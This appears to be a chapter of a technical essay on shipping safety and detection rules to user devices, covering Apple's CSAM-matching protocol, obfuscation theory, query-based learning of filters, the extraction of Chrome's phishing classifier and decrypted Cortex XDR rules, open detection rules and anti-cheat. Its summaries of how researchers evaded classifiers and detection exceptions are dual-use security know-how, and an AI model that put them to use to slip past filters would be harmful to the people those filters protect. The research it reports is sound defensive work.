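In August 2021 Apple proposed a system that would use a new perceptual hash, NeuralHash, to match photos on the device. Microsoft's widely used PhotoDNA gives an altered copy of a photo a similar hash (Caudill, 2021), while NeuralHash was meant to give it an identical one. Apple needed identical hashes because its cryptography could test only whether two values were equal. Caudill found Apple's description of the algorithm fairly minimal.

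The details came out only about a week later. A developer found a version of NeuralHash in an iPhone operating system that Apple had already released, and rebuilt it to run on an ordinary computer. Others soon published pairs of different images with the same hash. Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the one it planned to use, and that its servers would check every apparent match with a second, secret hash.

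The discovery exposed the matching method but not the list. To make a harmless picture that would trigger a false match, an attacker would still need the hash of a listed image. However, people could now test in private whether an altered picture kept its hash, which is a problem for robustness. Apple could keep its second hash secret because it would run only on Apple's servers, but the first had to run on the phone, so Apple could at most delay its discovery.

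### Matching without learning the result

To keep the list secret, Apple used private set intersection, a family of methods that let two parties find out which items they have in common without revealing the rest. *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2021) describes Apple's version as a new variant. Its designers wanted it to reveal nothing about the list to the phone except its size, and almost nothing to Apple about photos that weren't on the list (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, *The Apple PSI System*, 2021).

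The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that one can add together or multiply by a whole number. Multiplying a point is easy, but working out the multiplier from the result is infeasible. A public function H turns every image hash into a point on the curve.

Apple's server blinds the point for each listed image by multiplying it by a secret number α. The server arranges the blinded points in a table, fills the empty cells with random points, and sends the table to every phone in a system update. It also sends L = αG, where G is a shared public point. With an ordinary hashed list, the phone's owner could hash a guess and look it up. Here they would also have to multiply the guess's point by α, which they don't know, so they can't tell which cells hold listed images and which hold random points.

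When the user adds a photo with the image hash y, the phone finds the cell where y would be if it were listed, and takes the point P from it. (The actual protocol checks two cells.) The phone then picks two random numbers, β and γ, and computes two new points:

Q = βH(y) + γG

S = βP + γL

If the photo is on the list, P is αH(y). Since L is αG, S equals α(βH(y) + γG), which is αQ. If the photo isn't on the list, S is a random point with no useful relation to Q. The phone makes a key from S, encrypts a small package of data with it, and sends Apple a voucher containing the encrypted package and Q. Apple multiplies Q by α, makes a key from the result and tries to decrypt the package. The key works only if the photo was on the list.

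The phone creates the voucher and has access to its contents, but can't determine whether Apple will be able to open it. That would require checking whether S equals αQ without having α, and cryptographers believe no efficient method can do this.

Apple didn't want a single match to let it see anyone's photos, so the protocol adds a threshold. The phone encrypts the information about each photo a second time, with a key it keeps secret, and puts one share of this key in each voucher. The shares work like points on a curve. Two points determine a straight line, and more complicated curves need more points. Apple can collect shares only from vouchers that match, and can reconstruct the key only when it has more than the threshold number of shares. It planned to start with a threshold of about 30 photos.

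Below the threshold, Apple would still see which vouchers matched, though not what was in them. The phone also sends synthetic matches, which look real but don't count towards the threshold, so that Apple can't be sure how many listed photos a person has.

### Why the phone can't act on a match

The list stays hidden from the phone only because the phone never receives the match results. Bhowmick and colleagues insist on withholding even the number of matching photos. If the phone received that number, its owner could add a test image, see whether the number went up, and repeat this with other images to find out what was on the list.

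To blur a picture or block a page, a phone needs the match result immediately. Apple's protocol hides that result from the phone, so it suits a vendor that wants to be told about matches, but not one that wants the phone to act on them without reporting them to anybody.

The server could send the answer back. Some systems for checking whether a password has appeared in a data breach do something like this, so users learn whether their own password is on the list without receiving the other entries. The server can also limit how many guesses each person makes, which isn't possible with an ordinary hashed list. But the check no longer works offline, and people with many accounts could share their results. If the entries are easy to guess, as in a list of slurs, people could still work them out, though more slowly.

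The protocol also does not try to guarantee integrity. Bhowmick and colleagues accept that someone who has tampered with their phone can keep photos out of the system, and they leave it to other checks to catch false reports. Apple's design let users avoid scanning by not uploading their photos to iCloud, its online storage service.

### The dispute over client-side scanning

Apple intended to use the system on photos that users were uploading to iCloud. If an account passed the threshold, a person at Apple would review the matches and could report the user. Security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that governments might use the system for mass surveillance. Apple responded on 13 August 2021 with a longer account of its security requirements and the threats it had considered, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System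 in New Document* (2021). Apple said it would include a hash only if child-safety organizations in at least two countries had submitted it. It would also send everyone the same list and publish a hash of the whole list, so that people could check that they had the same list.

Two months later, Abelson and colleagues argued that no such design could be safe enough. They acknowledged that Apple had used some of the best people in security and cryptography. Their main objection was that scanning on a server covers what people have chosen to share, while client-side scanning can reach everything on their own devices. Apple's plan covered only photos bound for iCloud and only images of child abuse, but Apple or a government could change those limits later. Users could not see which images the list covered, so they would struggle to notice if someone added political material.

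Abelson and colleagues also thought the secrecy would attract attackers. A foreign government that wanted to find people who had a certain picture could infiltrate one of the organizations that supplied the hashes, and would have more reason to try if outsiders could not inspect the list. The researchers therefore wanted the details of such systems, including their decision-making algorithms, to be open to audit.

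Apple's promise to require two organizations in different countries is a good answer to part of this, because an infiltrator would have to succeed twice. It does less about a government that can put pressure on Apple itself. The published hash would show people that they had the same list as everyone else, but not what was on it. (Cryptographers have proposed proofs that would let the public check some facts about a hidden list.)

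How far these objections apply to other safety rules depends on who receives the alert. Abelson and colleagues say their analysis holds whoever receives it, including a parent, and they worry about controlling partners and relatives as well as governments. But they distinguish client-side scanning from antivirus software and ad blockers, which protect the user. A phishing warning shown only to the phone's owner can still be wrong or block too much, but it doesn't report anyone to the police.

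Updates to the blog post *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection* record that Apple postponed the system in early September 2021 and later dropped it. In 2023 the company said that scanning people's private iCloud data would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands for broader surveillance, which was close to its critics' reasoning. Hardly anyone had disputed the proofs that the protocol would hide the list, but many people disliked having a phone search its owner's photos for images that the owner couldn't look up.

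Apple did go ahead with the nudity warnings for children that it had announced at the same time. The phone must determine immediately whether to blur a picture, so the feature uses an ordinary classifier on the device, and anyone using the phone can see the result.

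## Learning the rules from the device's answers

The owner of a phone learns something about its nudity classifier each time it blurs a picture, even without opening the file that contains the classifier. If a filter only answers "allow" or "block", each answer carries at most one bit, so nobody can be sure of identifying one rule out of 2^n possibilities with fewer than n answers. But a simple rule can be learned from a single answer. If a phone locks a child out of games after 90 minutes, the child learns the whole rule the first time it happens.

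### What perfect hiding would mean

Even if a vendor could scramble a filter so well that reading the program was no help, people could still run it. The most the vendor can hope for is that they learn only what running it shows them. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a revised version of a 2001 paper, define a program that meets this standard as a "virtual black box".

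An obfuscator O takes a program P and produces a new program O(P), which does the same thing and isn't vastly bigger or slower. Imagine an attacker A who holds O(P) and wants to answer some yes-or-no question about P, such as whether a filter contains any political terms. Imagine also a simulator S, who has only black-box access to P. The obfuscator meets the definition if for every efficient attacker A there is an efficient simulator S such that

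| Pr[A says yes] − Pr[S says yes] |

is negligible for every program P. In other words, holding the code gives the attacker no real advantage over black-box access.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for all programs. Their proof starts with two long random strings, α and β, and two small programs. Program C returns β if its input is α, and returns zeros for any other input. Program D takes another program as its input, runs that program on α, and returns 1 only if the result is β.

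Someone with black-box access to C and D will almost certainly see only zeros, because they would have to guess α to see anything else. They therefore can't tell C apart from a program that always returns zeros. But someone who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can give C to D as input. D then returns 1, which it would practically never do for the program that always returns zeros. The attacker can now tell the two apart without understanding the code, which queries alone would not have allowed. The rest of the proof combines C and D into a single program and extends the argument to circuits, which accept only inputs of a fixed length.

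The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, and even if the new program may occasionally give a different answer from the old one. However, Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and no vendor is likely to ship a filter that resembles it. The theorem rules out a tool that can hide every program, but a vendor might still be able to hide a particular nudity classifier. Researchers have found ways to hide some very simple functions, such as a check that accepts exactly one input, which is roughly what an entry on a hashed list does.

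The same paper makes a simpler observation that probably matters more for safety rules. If someone can reconstruct a function completely from its answers, even ideal obfuscation protects nothing. The vendor could publish such a rule in plain text and still meet the definition, since readers would learn nothing they couldn't have learned by querying the device. The German blocklist would have had this problem under any obfuscator, because people could have tried the same candidate domains on the router itself, as long as it revealed which addresses it blocked.

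### What newer obfuscation changes

Barak and colleagues also suggested a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which their proof doesn't rule out. If two programs of the same size always give the same answers, iO makes their obfuscated versions impossible to tell apart in practice.

Suppose a filter blocks any message containing an entry on its list. One version of the list has both "casino" and the redundant entry "casino bonus". Another has only "casino", plus padding to make it the same size. Both block the same messages, so after iO nobody could tell which list the vendor had used. Anyone could still find out that "casino" is blocked by typing it.

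This guarantee is stronger than it sounds. Barak and colleagues showed that an efficient iO method would be about as good as any other obfuscator at making two programs hard to tell apart. Building one was difficult. Researchers proposed candidates from 2013 onwards, and others kept finding ways to break them (Quanta Magazine, 2020). Then *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021) showed how to build iO on mathematical assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years.

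Nobody can use cryptographic obfuscation on a phone or any other device. In *Obfuscation*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes the running time of the well-founded methods as "literally galactic". A newer approach, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park's *Diamond iO* (2025), removes one of the main bottlenecks but keeps another computationally demanding step. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) rates it as still infeasible to run, and its security depends on much less tested assumptions. A third approach, local mixing, fills a program with junk and repeatedly swaps small pieces of it for equivalent ones. No proof ties its security to a well-studied mathematical problem, and *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) calls it "a wild and risky bet".

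The obfuscation constructions with well-founded assumptions would not be secure against quantum computers, according to *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025). *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) describes the existence of a quantum-proof version as the main open question in the field. It notes that the current lattice-based candidates all depend on new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

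A fast and secure version of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would be a big improvement on the obfuscation that failed to protect DVD and Widevine keys. It could protect a key inside a program and hide how a vendor had written a rule. But the obfuscated program would still have to give the same answers, so a rule that can be learned from those answers would be no harder to learn.

### How many answers it takes

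An attacker seldom needs the whole rule. A spammer, for example, needs only one version of an advertisement that gets through the filter and still sells the product. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) develops a theory around this smaller goal. It assumes that the spammer can send any message to an account behind the filter and see whether it arrives. The spammer also has one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can guess which features the filter considers. Each change to the advertisement weakens the sales pitch.

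The main results are about linear classifiers, which add up the weighted features of a message and block it if the total is above a threshold. Many spam filters worked this way. If the features can vary smoothly, a spammer can use a manageable number of queries to get as close as they like to the smallest change that gets their message past the filter.

Words are different, because a message either contains a word or doesn't. Lowd and Meek proved that it can be extremely hard to find out whether a particular word affects the filter at all, because the problem is NP-complete and no known method solves every case efficiently. But even if many of the filter's weights stay secret, a spammer can efficiently find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided every change counts equally.

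Some rules are hard to learn from the device's answers. If a filter blocks everything except two particular messages, someone who knows one of them can find the other only by guessing. Few safety rules can be that strict, since users need to send ordinary messages.

To test the theory in practice, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled, then simulated an attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. With a list of 23,000 dictionary words, the attack took a median of 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With lists of 1,000 words, the medians were between 9,000 and 25,000. At least half of the successful runs came within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%.

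These figures exclude the runs in which the simulated spammer couldn't get started, 16% for one filter and 28% for the other. But the researchers hadn't designed their method to save queries, and they expected that a knowledgeable attacker could succeed with far fewer. They also left open whether anything learned about a filter would still be useful after the vendor retrained it.

Virus scanners' rules could be learned much faster. In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) studied three commercial scanners using viruses written in Visual Basic. They asked whether someone could work out a scanner's signature, the part of a virus it looks for, from its answers alone. They assumed that the signature was fixed and that at least one kind of disguise would hide it from the scanner. Under these assumptions, the number of queries grows roughly with the length of the signature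 multiplied by the logarithm of the length of the virus. For a four-statement signature in a thousand-line virus, that suggests dozens of queries.

The method recovered signatures in many cases. When the researchers saved a draft of their paper containing the signatures, the antivirus program on one author's computer quarantined the file. The method failed when the scanner used the entire virus as the signature, because no individual statement stood out. But whole-virus signatures also caught less. One scanner used them for three of the viruses and missed every altered version of those three in the tests.

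Vendors can try to design scanners that are harder to study. In 2006 the French computer virus researcher Éric Filiol proposed a partly random scanning scheme that would greatly limit what one person could learn from the scanner's answers. Several people who pooled their results could still defeat it, which is a serious weakness in a product with millions of users.

### Apple's engraving filter

Auditors can also learn a filter's rules from its answers. In 2021, researchers investigated which short messages Apple refused to engrave on some of its products. This filter ran on Apple's server, not on a device. As a customer typed, the online store sent the text to the server, which returned either an approval or a request for a different message.

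For *Engrave Danger* (2021), Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto submitted 505,902 terms to the filter for each of six regions in May and June 2021. The terms came from its large collection of words censored by Chinese apps and from open-source projects. It found 1,105 different rules across the six regions. Mainland China had 1,045 filtered keywords, and the United States had 170.

Citizen Lab found no political censorship in the United States, Canada or Japan, but in mainland China it found nearly as many rules about politics as about sex, vulgarity and illicit goods. Apple refused the Chinese words for "human rights" and "freedom of the press", as well as the names of dissidents. Some of the political rules also applied in Hong Kong and Taiwan, though Citizen Lab knew of no law in Taiwan that would justify them.

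By varying the blocked terms slightly, the researchers also worked out how the filter handled different spellings. Its allowance for misspellings made it match "banner" to a racial slur, which explained why Apple had refused to engrave the word for a customer who complained on Twitter. The researchers found clues to where the rules came from, too. Apple blocked ten Chinese names with the surname Zhang, most of no obvious significance, and the same names appeared on a list used for another company's products. Citizen Lab concluded that Apple had copied many entries without understanding them. Apple replied that it largely curated its rules by hand and that no third parties or government agencies were involved.

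Still, as Citizen Lab's *Apple Engraving Censorship Explained* acknowledges, this method can't produce a complete list. It finds a blocked phrase only if someone thinks to test it. An AirTag has room for only four characters. With the 26 letters of the English alphabet, that allows about 475,000 engravings, fewer than the number of terms the group tested. But 3,500 common Chinese characters allow about 150 trillion, and engravings on an iPad can be longer.

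In *Engrave Condition*, Knockel and Ruan (2022) repeated the experiment for Citizen Lab in February 2022. They also tested words from a profanity filter that Apple shipped with the iPhone's operating system to censor captions for Siri, its voice assistant. These words revealed new rules in every region, so a list on customers' phones had helped outsiders map one that Apple kept on its server.

Knockel and Ruan also couldn't always tell whether a rule was new, and testing more words wouldn't have helped. In Taiwan and Hong Kong, Apple had removed a rule against any engraving with the Chinese character for faeces, and their tests now found two longer banned phrases with the same character. Apple might have just added them, or the broader rule might have hidden them all along. Knockel and Ruan thought one of them had probably been there before, because it appeared on an older list that resembled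 Apple's, but they couldn't confirm this from the filter's answers. An auditor who could read the list would have seen any redundant entries at once.

Even an incomplete list was enough to document a lot of overblocking. By the time of the second study, Apple had dropped its political rules in Taiwan but kept them in Hong Kong.

### Asking a server and asking a device

A company that runs a filter on its own server can count each customer's queries, log them, slow them down or refuse to answer them, but it has to choose to do so. In Citizen Lab's first study, Apple's server answered more than three million submissions from a university network.

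The table below shows roughly how much a limit could matter. It assumes a device can run 1,000 tests a second, which is slow for a word list but would be very fast for a large AI model. The spam figures are the lowest and highest medians from Lowd and Meek's experiments, followed by their worst case.

| Task | Number of tests | Device, 1,000 a second | Server, 1 a second | Server, 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
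| Spam filter, lowest median | 9,000 | 9 seconds | 2.5 hours | 9 days |
| Spam filter, highest median | 261,000 | 4 minutes | 3 days | 9 months |
| Engraving terms, one region | 505,902 | 8 minutes | 6 days | 17 months |
| Spam filter, worst case | 6.5 million | 1.8 hours | 75 days | 18 years |

A limit of 1,000 tests a day would hardly inconvenience a customer engraving an iPad, but it would make a study like Citizen Lab's very slow unless the group used many accounts or addresses. It would slow a spammer in the same way. A server can't easily tell an auditor from an attacker, so limiting queries to stop attackers also limits auditors, unless the company gives auditors separate access.

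On a device, the vendor could build a counter into the filter, but the owner can often copy the program and restart the count from a fresh copy. As Buterin points out, even an obfuscated program can't stop people from copying it, so it can't keep a reliable count by itself.

Many phones use trusted hardware to slow down anyone who enters the wrong passcode several times. The same hardware could limit how often someone tests a filter, but the limit would have to be much higher. An owner needs only a few attempts at a passcode, while a filter may have to check every message and picture that a busy teenager receives. A patient attacker could therefore still run a great many tests, and could buy a second phone to run more.

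The vendor also can't see what happens on the device unless the device reports it. If a filter runs on a company's server, the company might see from its logs that someone is probing the filter, and which gap they have found, in time to fix it. Apple doesn't receive the photos that Communication Safety checks, so it wouldn't notice if somebody ran a hundred thousand test pictures through the classifier.

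## Detection rules in antivirus software and web browsers

For decades, malware writers have been able to install the same antivirus scanner as their intended victims and privately test each version of their program on it. Antivirus companies ship their detection rules anyway, because a scanner has to recognize an attack on the machine where it happens. Their experience is probably a better guide to safety rules than the film industry's, since hardly anyone wants a detection rule for its own sake. People read one to evade it, check it, or build a rival product.

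### How the rules reach millions of machines

The traditional detection rule is a signature, a pattern that a scanner looks for in files. Many vendors write signatures in a format called YARA. A YARA rule lists pieces of text or code and specifies which combinations count as a match. Malware authors can often remove the pattern, so vendors also write behavioural rules, which describe what a program does while it runs. A behavioural rule might raise an alert when a document starts a program that then reads saved passwords.

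Organizations install Cortex XDR, made by the American security company Palo Alto Networks, on their computers to detect intruders. It uses behavioural rules, which customers receive automatically in content updates if they are the company's standard ones. According to VPNCentral's *Researchers decrypt Palo Alto Cortex XDR BIOC rules*, the rules cover running programs, files, network activity and the database where Windows keeps its settings. Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex XDR and Traps Content Update Release Notes (Version 2160)* (2026) lists changes to seven components in one update, including behavioural rules for Windows, macOS and Linux, and an allow list of items for a scanner to ignore.

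Content updates let a vendor respond to a new attack without replacing the whole product. When the security firm SafeBreach presented a way around some of Cortex XDR's protections, Palo Alto Networks told customers in its *PAN-SA-2024-0005 Informational Bulletin* (2024) that a recent content update detected and blocked the technique.

Palo Alto encrypts its behavioural rules to stop outsiders from tampering with or analysing them, according to Cyber Security News' *Researchers Decrypt and Exploit Encrypted Palo Alto Cortex XDR BIOC Rules*. A digital signature is enough to reveal tampering, so only preventing analysis requires encryption. ClamAV, an open-source scanner that Cisco maintains, digitally signs its main databases of malware signatures, and anyone can unpack and read them. Vendors may also scramble their files because another scanner can flag a readable list of malware signatures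 as malware, as Christodorescu and Jha found when they saved their draft.

### What stays on the server

A vendor can also keep its most valuable rules off customers' machines. Google detects phishing pages, which imitate a bank or another trusted site, partly in the Chrome browser and partly on its own servers. *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif) describes the server's classifier as of 2009. It examined millions of pages a day, most of them from links in spam sent to Gmail users. Google retrained it daily on about ten million samples. In the first six months of 2009, the classifier added 165,382 phishing pages to the blocklist that Google supplies to Chrome and other browsers.

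Besides the page itself, this classifier used data on where the site was hosted, how Google's search engine ranked it, and how much of the email from its domain was spam. A phisher can rewrite a page in minutes but can't easily give a new domain a good reputation. Google could describe the classifier publicly without helping phishers much, since nobody outside the company could run a private copy of it or look up all the same data.

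The blocklist always lags behind new phishing pages, however, and those pages are short-lived. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which 75% of victims reached a phishing page before blocklists included it. Chrome therefore also has a small classifier, which can assess a page that nobody has reported yet.

### Reading Chrome's phishing filter

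In 2016, when Chrome had over a billion users, Liang, Su and colleagues reported in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* that they had extracted 2,130 scoring rules from this local classifier. The first rule was a constant, and each of the others combined between one and four features of a page, such as a word in its text or a part of its web address. Each rule had a positive weight if it made the page more suspicious and a negative weight if it made the page less so.

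The browser gave each feature a value between 0 and 1, with 0 for a feature that was absent. It multiplied the values within a rule, multiplied the result by the rule's weight w, and added everything up:

L = w₁ + Σ wᵢ × (product of the feature values in rule i)

score = e^L / (1 + e^L)

If the evidence is evenly balanced, L is 0 and the score is 0.5, which was also the threshold. One rule the researchers printed had a weight of about 2.52, enough to raise an evenly balanced page's score to 0.93. Another had a weight of about −1.27. If both applied in full to such a page, its score would be 0.78.

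The browser let a page load if it scored below 0.5. If the score was higher, the browser sent the page's address to Google, and blocked the page only if a larger classifier on Google's servers also classified it as phishing. A phisher who got past the small classifier in the browser therefore avoided the second check too, though Google could still find the page in other ways, such as through spam or a user's report.

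Google had tried to keep the rules confidential by hashing their features. Once the researchers had found the weights in the browser's memory, they could read that a feature was worth, say, 2.52 points, but not what the feature was. The hashing had the same weakness as the German blocklist, because people could guess the features, which were mostly web domains, parts of addresses, and short phrases in everyday language.

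Liang and colleagues guessed 801 of the 995 features they needed to guess and worked out another 14 directly. The features based on addresses and links took about half an hour of computing, and those based on the page's text took longer. They could then read 1,807 rules (84.8%) in full and another 196 in part, while 127 (6%) stayed entirely hidden. Of the hundred rules with the strongest negative weights, which count most in a page's favour, they recovered 77 in full and 21 in part.

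Liang and colleagues used the recovered rules to alter 100 real phishing pages, and the classifier in the then-current version of Chrome accepted all 100. Google's engineers had argued that a phisher could not disguise a page from their server's classifier without spoiling the imitation or spending a lot of effort. The test showed that this did not hold for a classifier that phishers could study on their own computers, because small, targeted changes were enough.

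They also considered how Google might hide the features better. Longer phrases would be much harder to guess blindly, but a phrase helps the filter only if it occurs on real web pages, and a guesser can collect those pages and try every phrase in them. Obfuscating the browser's code would only slow down people trying to extract the features, so they concluded that protecting a classifier on the user's device remained an open problem.

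Google later added a classifier that checks an image of the page. In 2023, Miao, Feng and colleagues found in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* that attackers could evade this classifier too, although fairly simple defences helped a good deal.

### How well the filter works in practice

These experiments measured what a well-informed attacker could do. Pourmohamad and colleagues tracked how Chrome's filter performed against ordinary phishing for three years, from version 79 to version 108, and found that it detected only 14% of phishing sites.

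The researchers also set up test sites and watched how quickly Google blocked them. In May 2020, the local classifier made little difference, and sites got onto the blocklist mainly when somebody reported them. The researchers shared their results with the Chrome team in February 2021, and the team agreed and said it was working on improvements. By April 2023, Google was blocking 10% of the plain test sites within an hour and 51% within a week. It still missed most sites that used cloaking, which means showing a harmless page to visitors who look like security software.

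The filter never blocked test sites that had no login form. The researchers suspect it relied too heavily on these forms, which would be a serious gap because scam pages can ask for things other than passwords. A phisher who has never read the rules, or even heard of Chrome's classifier, could get past it by accident with a scam that has no login form.

Keeping the filter secret would therefore have helped little with most of the phishing pages that Chrome missed. The filter has to be small and fast enough to run on every page a person opens, and it can't use most of the evidence on Google's servers. Whittaker and colleagues reported that the server's classifier correctly identified more than 90% of phishing pages. The figures come from different years and samples, so they aren't directly comparable, but one would expect a large gap. A vendor that moves a safety rule from its servers to a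 phone may lose more accuracy by shrinking the rule than by exposing it.

The local filter is still useful because the phishing pages it catches in their first hour are ones the blocklist would probably have missed. It also reports suspicious pages to Google, which can add them to the blocklist that Firefox, Safari and Opera also use. One person's browser can therefore help protect other people, but only because it sends information about the page to the vendor. Apple's nudity filter could not do the same without giving up the privacy it was built to protect.

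### The exceptions in Cortex XDR

Palo Alto Networks' rules were harder to read than Google's, because the company had encrypted them instead of hashing their parts. But the software on each computer had to decrypt the rules to use them. InfoGuard Labs, a security research team, studied two versions of the company's Windows software while testing an organization's defences. Cyber Security News reports that the team worked out how the software produced its decryption key from material stored with the product, and could then read all the behavioural rules.

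The team found many built-in exceptions. According to Palo Alto Networks' *BIOC rule details*, an event that matches an exception doesn't trigger an alert. Some exceptions were very broad. One switched off about half of the behavioural rules for any program that met a simple condition, which an attacker could easily do. InfoGuard showed that these rules then raised no alert for a well-known password-stealing technique. VPNCentral notes that Cortex XDR has other layers of protection, which the exception did not necessarily affect.

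InfoGuard reported its findings to Palo Alto in July 2025 and didn't publish them until the company had released a fix at the end of February 2026. According to the researchers, as relayed by VPNCentral, Palo Alto's important change was removing the broad exceptions. The company also changed how the software produces the key. The researchers warned that attackers could still look for narrower exceptions in the rules.

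A company spokesperson told Cyber Security News that it had changed its encryption keys, taken out log messages that gave useful clues, and disguised the pieces of text involved in decryption. These measures make the rules harder to read without improving them. In the release notes for the update, the company said it had revised its behavioural rules for compatibility and to increase security coverage. That might include removing the exceptions, but the notes don't mention them. Customers who relied only on the company's statements would not have learned that half the behavioural rules had been so easy to avoid.

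The disclosure arguably created some of the risk. Before anyone had decrypted the rules, an attacker would have needed luck or a lot of testing to find the exception. InfoGuard's work made it possible to look up, and Cyber Security News reports that the decrypted rules are now public. Organizations that were slow to update became easier targets. Neither news report mentions a real attack that used the exception before the fix, so encryption may have kept it from criminals until then.

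But the same encryption had hidden the exception from customers. Many of them employ people who write detection rules, and an exception this broad would probably have alarmed some of those people. The absence of known attacks is also weak evidence that there were none, because an attacker who used the exception successfully would have set off fewer alerts and had no reason to tell anyone. Palo Alto's own engineers could always read the rules, and the exception stayed in place until outsiders complained.

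I think this is the more serious half of the story, since the exception was a mistake whether or not anybody could read it.

 Disclosure made it easier to exploit for a while, but it also led to the repair.

Vendors have an understandable reason to add exceptions, since a false alarm can stop a company's legitimate software and bring a complaint the same day, while a missed attack may go unnoticed for months. Engineers who hear mostly about false alarms will tend to make the exceptions too broad. Apple faces similar pressure from developers whose harmless requests its guardrail blocks. If a vendor responds to such complaints by adding exceptions, those may be the part of the rules that attackers most want to read.

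Palo Alto Networks' *PAN-SA-2022-0004* (2022) deals with outsiders learning which parts of a computer's file system an allow list excluded from analysis. The company said this knowledge did not weaken its protection of areas not on the list. It knew of no malicious use, expected the details to become public, and issued a content update.

### Vendors that publish their rules

By contrast, Elastic, which sells search and security software, said it had never meant its rules to be secret. It was responding to a researcher who, in 2021, decoded the rules that came with its protection for individual computers and posted about them, a few days after Elastic had released the product to all users. Elastic had compressed the files and scrambled them with a simple key, but thought no vendor could stop a sufficiently dedicated person from reading them.

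Elastic had already published the rules for its central monitoring system, which analyses records from a whole organization, and later published the rules that run on individual computers. Elastic's *Continued leadership in open and transparent security* says that this later collection contains every behavioural rule and YARA signature the product uses to block threats, and that outsiders can follow each change. The security vendor HarfangLab also keeps its rules open, according to Cyber Security News.

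Elastic publishes its rules mainly so that customers can see what the product covers and spend their own effort on the gaps. It expects attackers to obtain the rules anyway, by extracting them from a computer or by trial and error. It accepts that competitors may copy the rules, but believes its software for running them is a bigger advantage. A competitor would also have to keep the copy up to date. Elastic Security Labs' *2025 State of Detection Engineering at Elastic* (2025) describes how engineers revise the rules using data from alerts and from malware samples that they run for study.

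The argument depends on rules that still work when attackers know them. Elastic tries to write rules that detect behavior attackers can hardly avoid, and to use several layers of protection. For example, a program that steals saved passwords has to access them, whatever else its author changes. Some safety rules have a similar advantage. A nude photo has to show nudity, so a good classifier for it could remain useful even if it were no longer secret. A list of slurs is easier to evade, because a harasser who knows the list can choose another insult.

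Elastic's rules have exceptions too, for the same reason as Palo Alto's, and anyone can read them. Elastic told the researcher that other layers of protection make up for this. For example, if malware takes the name of a trusted program to benefit from an exception, the malware scanner still examines it, and a separate rule may detect the disguise.

In January 2025 Elastic began offering rewards to researchers who could get past its published rules on Windows. It wanted attacks that raised no alert, so avoiding one rule but setting off another didn't count as a full bypass. It also refused to pay for techniques that relied on the rules' exceptions. That is a sensible way to manage the budget, since anyone could find such techniques by reading the rules. But it excludes the kind of weakness that InfoGuard found in Cortex XDR, even though attackers could use such weaknesses too.

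Elastic gives people much less access to its machine-learning models for detecting malware than to its written rules. For the models, it pointed researchers to VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through many companies' scanners. This is black-box access, meaning people can see the models' results for a file but not how the models produced them.

Some customers would like more secrecy. In *Custom Elastic Defend endpoint protection rules?*, a thread on Elastic's forum, a user praised the open rules but said that attackers were studying them to plan ways around them. Elastic acknowledged the tension and said it planned to let each organization add its own private YARA rules. Private behavioural rules were a more distant plan, partly because they are technically harder to provide.

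The user's remark is some evidence that publication helps attackers, but it doesn't show that Elastic's product now detects less than it would have with secret rules. Elastic's posts contain arguments on this point but no measurements. A fair test would compare detection before and after publication, and separate the effect of openness from the effects of new malware and new rules. Attackers also test their programs against products with secret rules, so even a proven decline would have to be compared with any decline in those products' detection.

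Private additions would at least make it harder for an attacker to study all the rules before attacking. Someone who buys Elastic's product can read the public rules, but not the ones a particular bank has written for itself. To read those, the attacker would have to get into one of the bank's computers, where the rules might detect the break-in. A phone maker would find this hard to copy, because it sends the same safety rules to millions of people and an attacker can be one of them.

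## Anti-cheat software: frequent changes and delayed penalties

Makers of online games also send the same detection software to millions of people, some of whom are trying to defeat it. Antivirus customers want the scanner to work, but the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* points out that a player who has paid for a cheat wants the anti-cheat software to fail and will help the attack succeed. Game companies respond partly by changing their software often, so that what cheat makers learn soon goes out of date, and partly by hiding how they detected a cheat.

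### How a game watches its player's computer

The most popular cheats for shooting games show opponents through walls or aim the player's weapon. Both rely on information in the computer's memory, where the game must store opponents' positions before it can draw them. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied how 11 popular shooters defend themselves on the player's own machine. Their anti-cheat software typically hashes the game's files to detect changes, searches the other running programs for known cheats, and tries to keep those programs out of the game's memory. It often records hardware serial numbers too, so that a banned player can't simply return with a new account.

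An ordinary program can't see everything that happens on a Windows computer, so most leading anti-cheat systems install a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can inspect any program. Microsoft signs these drivers but doesn't sign cheats, which gives the game company's software more authority over the player's computer than a cheat has. Makers of DVD software never had this advantage. Cheat makers have sometimes overcome it by reaching the kernel through flaws in other companies' signed drivers. Valorant, a shooter from Riot Games, loads its anti-cheat driver when the computer starts so that a cheat can't load first.

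Some systems also check the hardware. Many competitive games are unavailable on Linux because the usual anti-cheat kernel drivers don't work there, and *TPM-Attest* (2026) proposes hardware checks as an alternative. A security chip would sign a record of every program the computer had run since it started, and the game's server could check the record in under 15 seconds.

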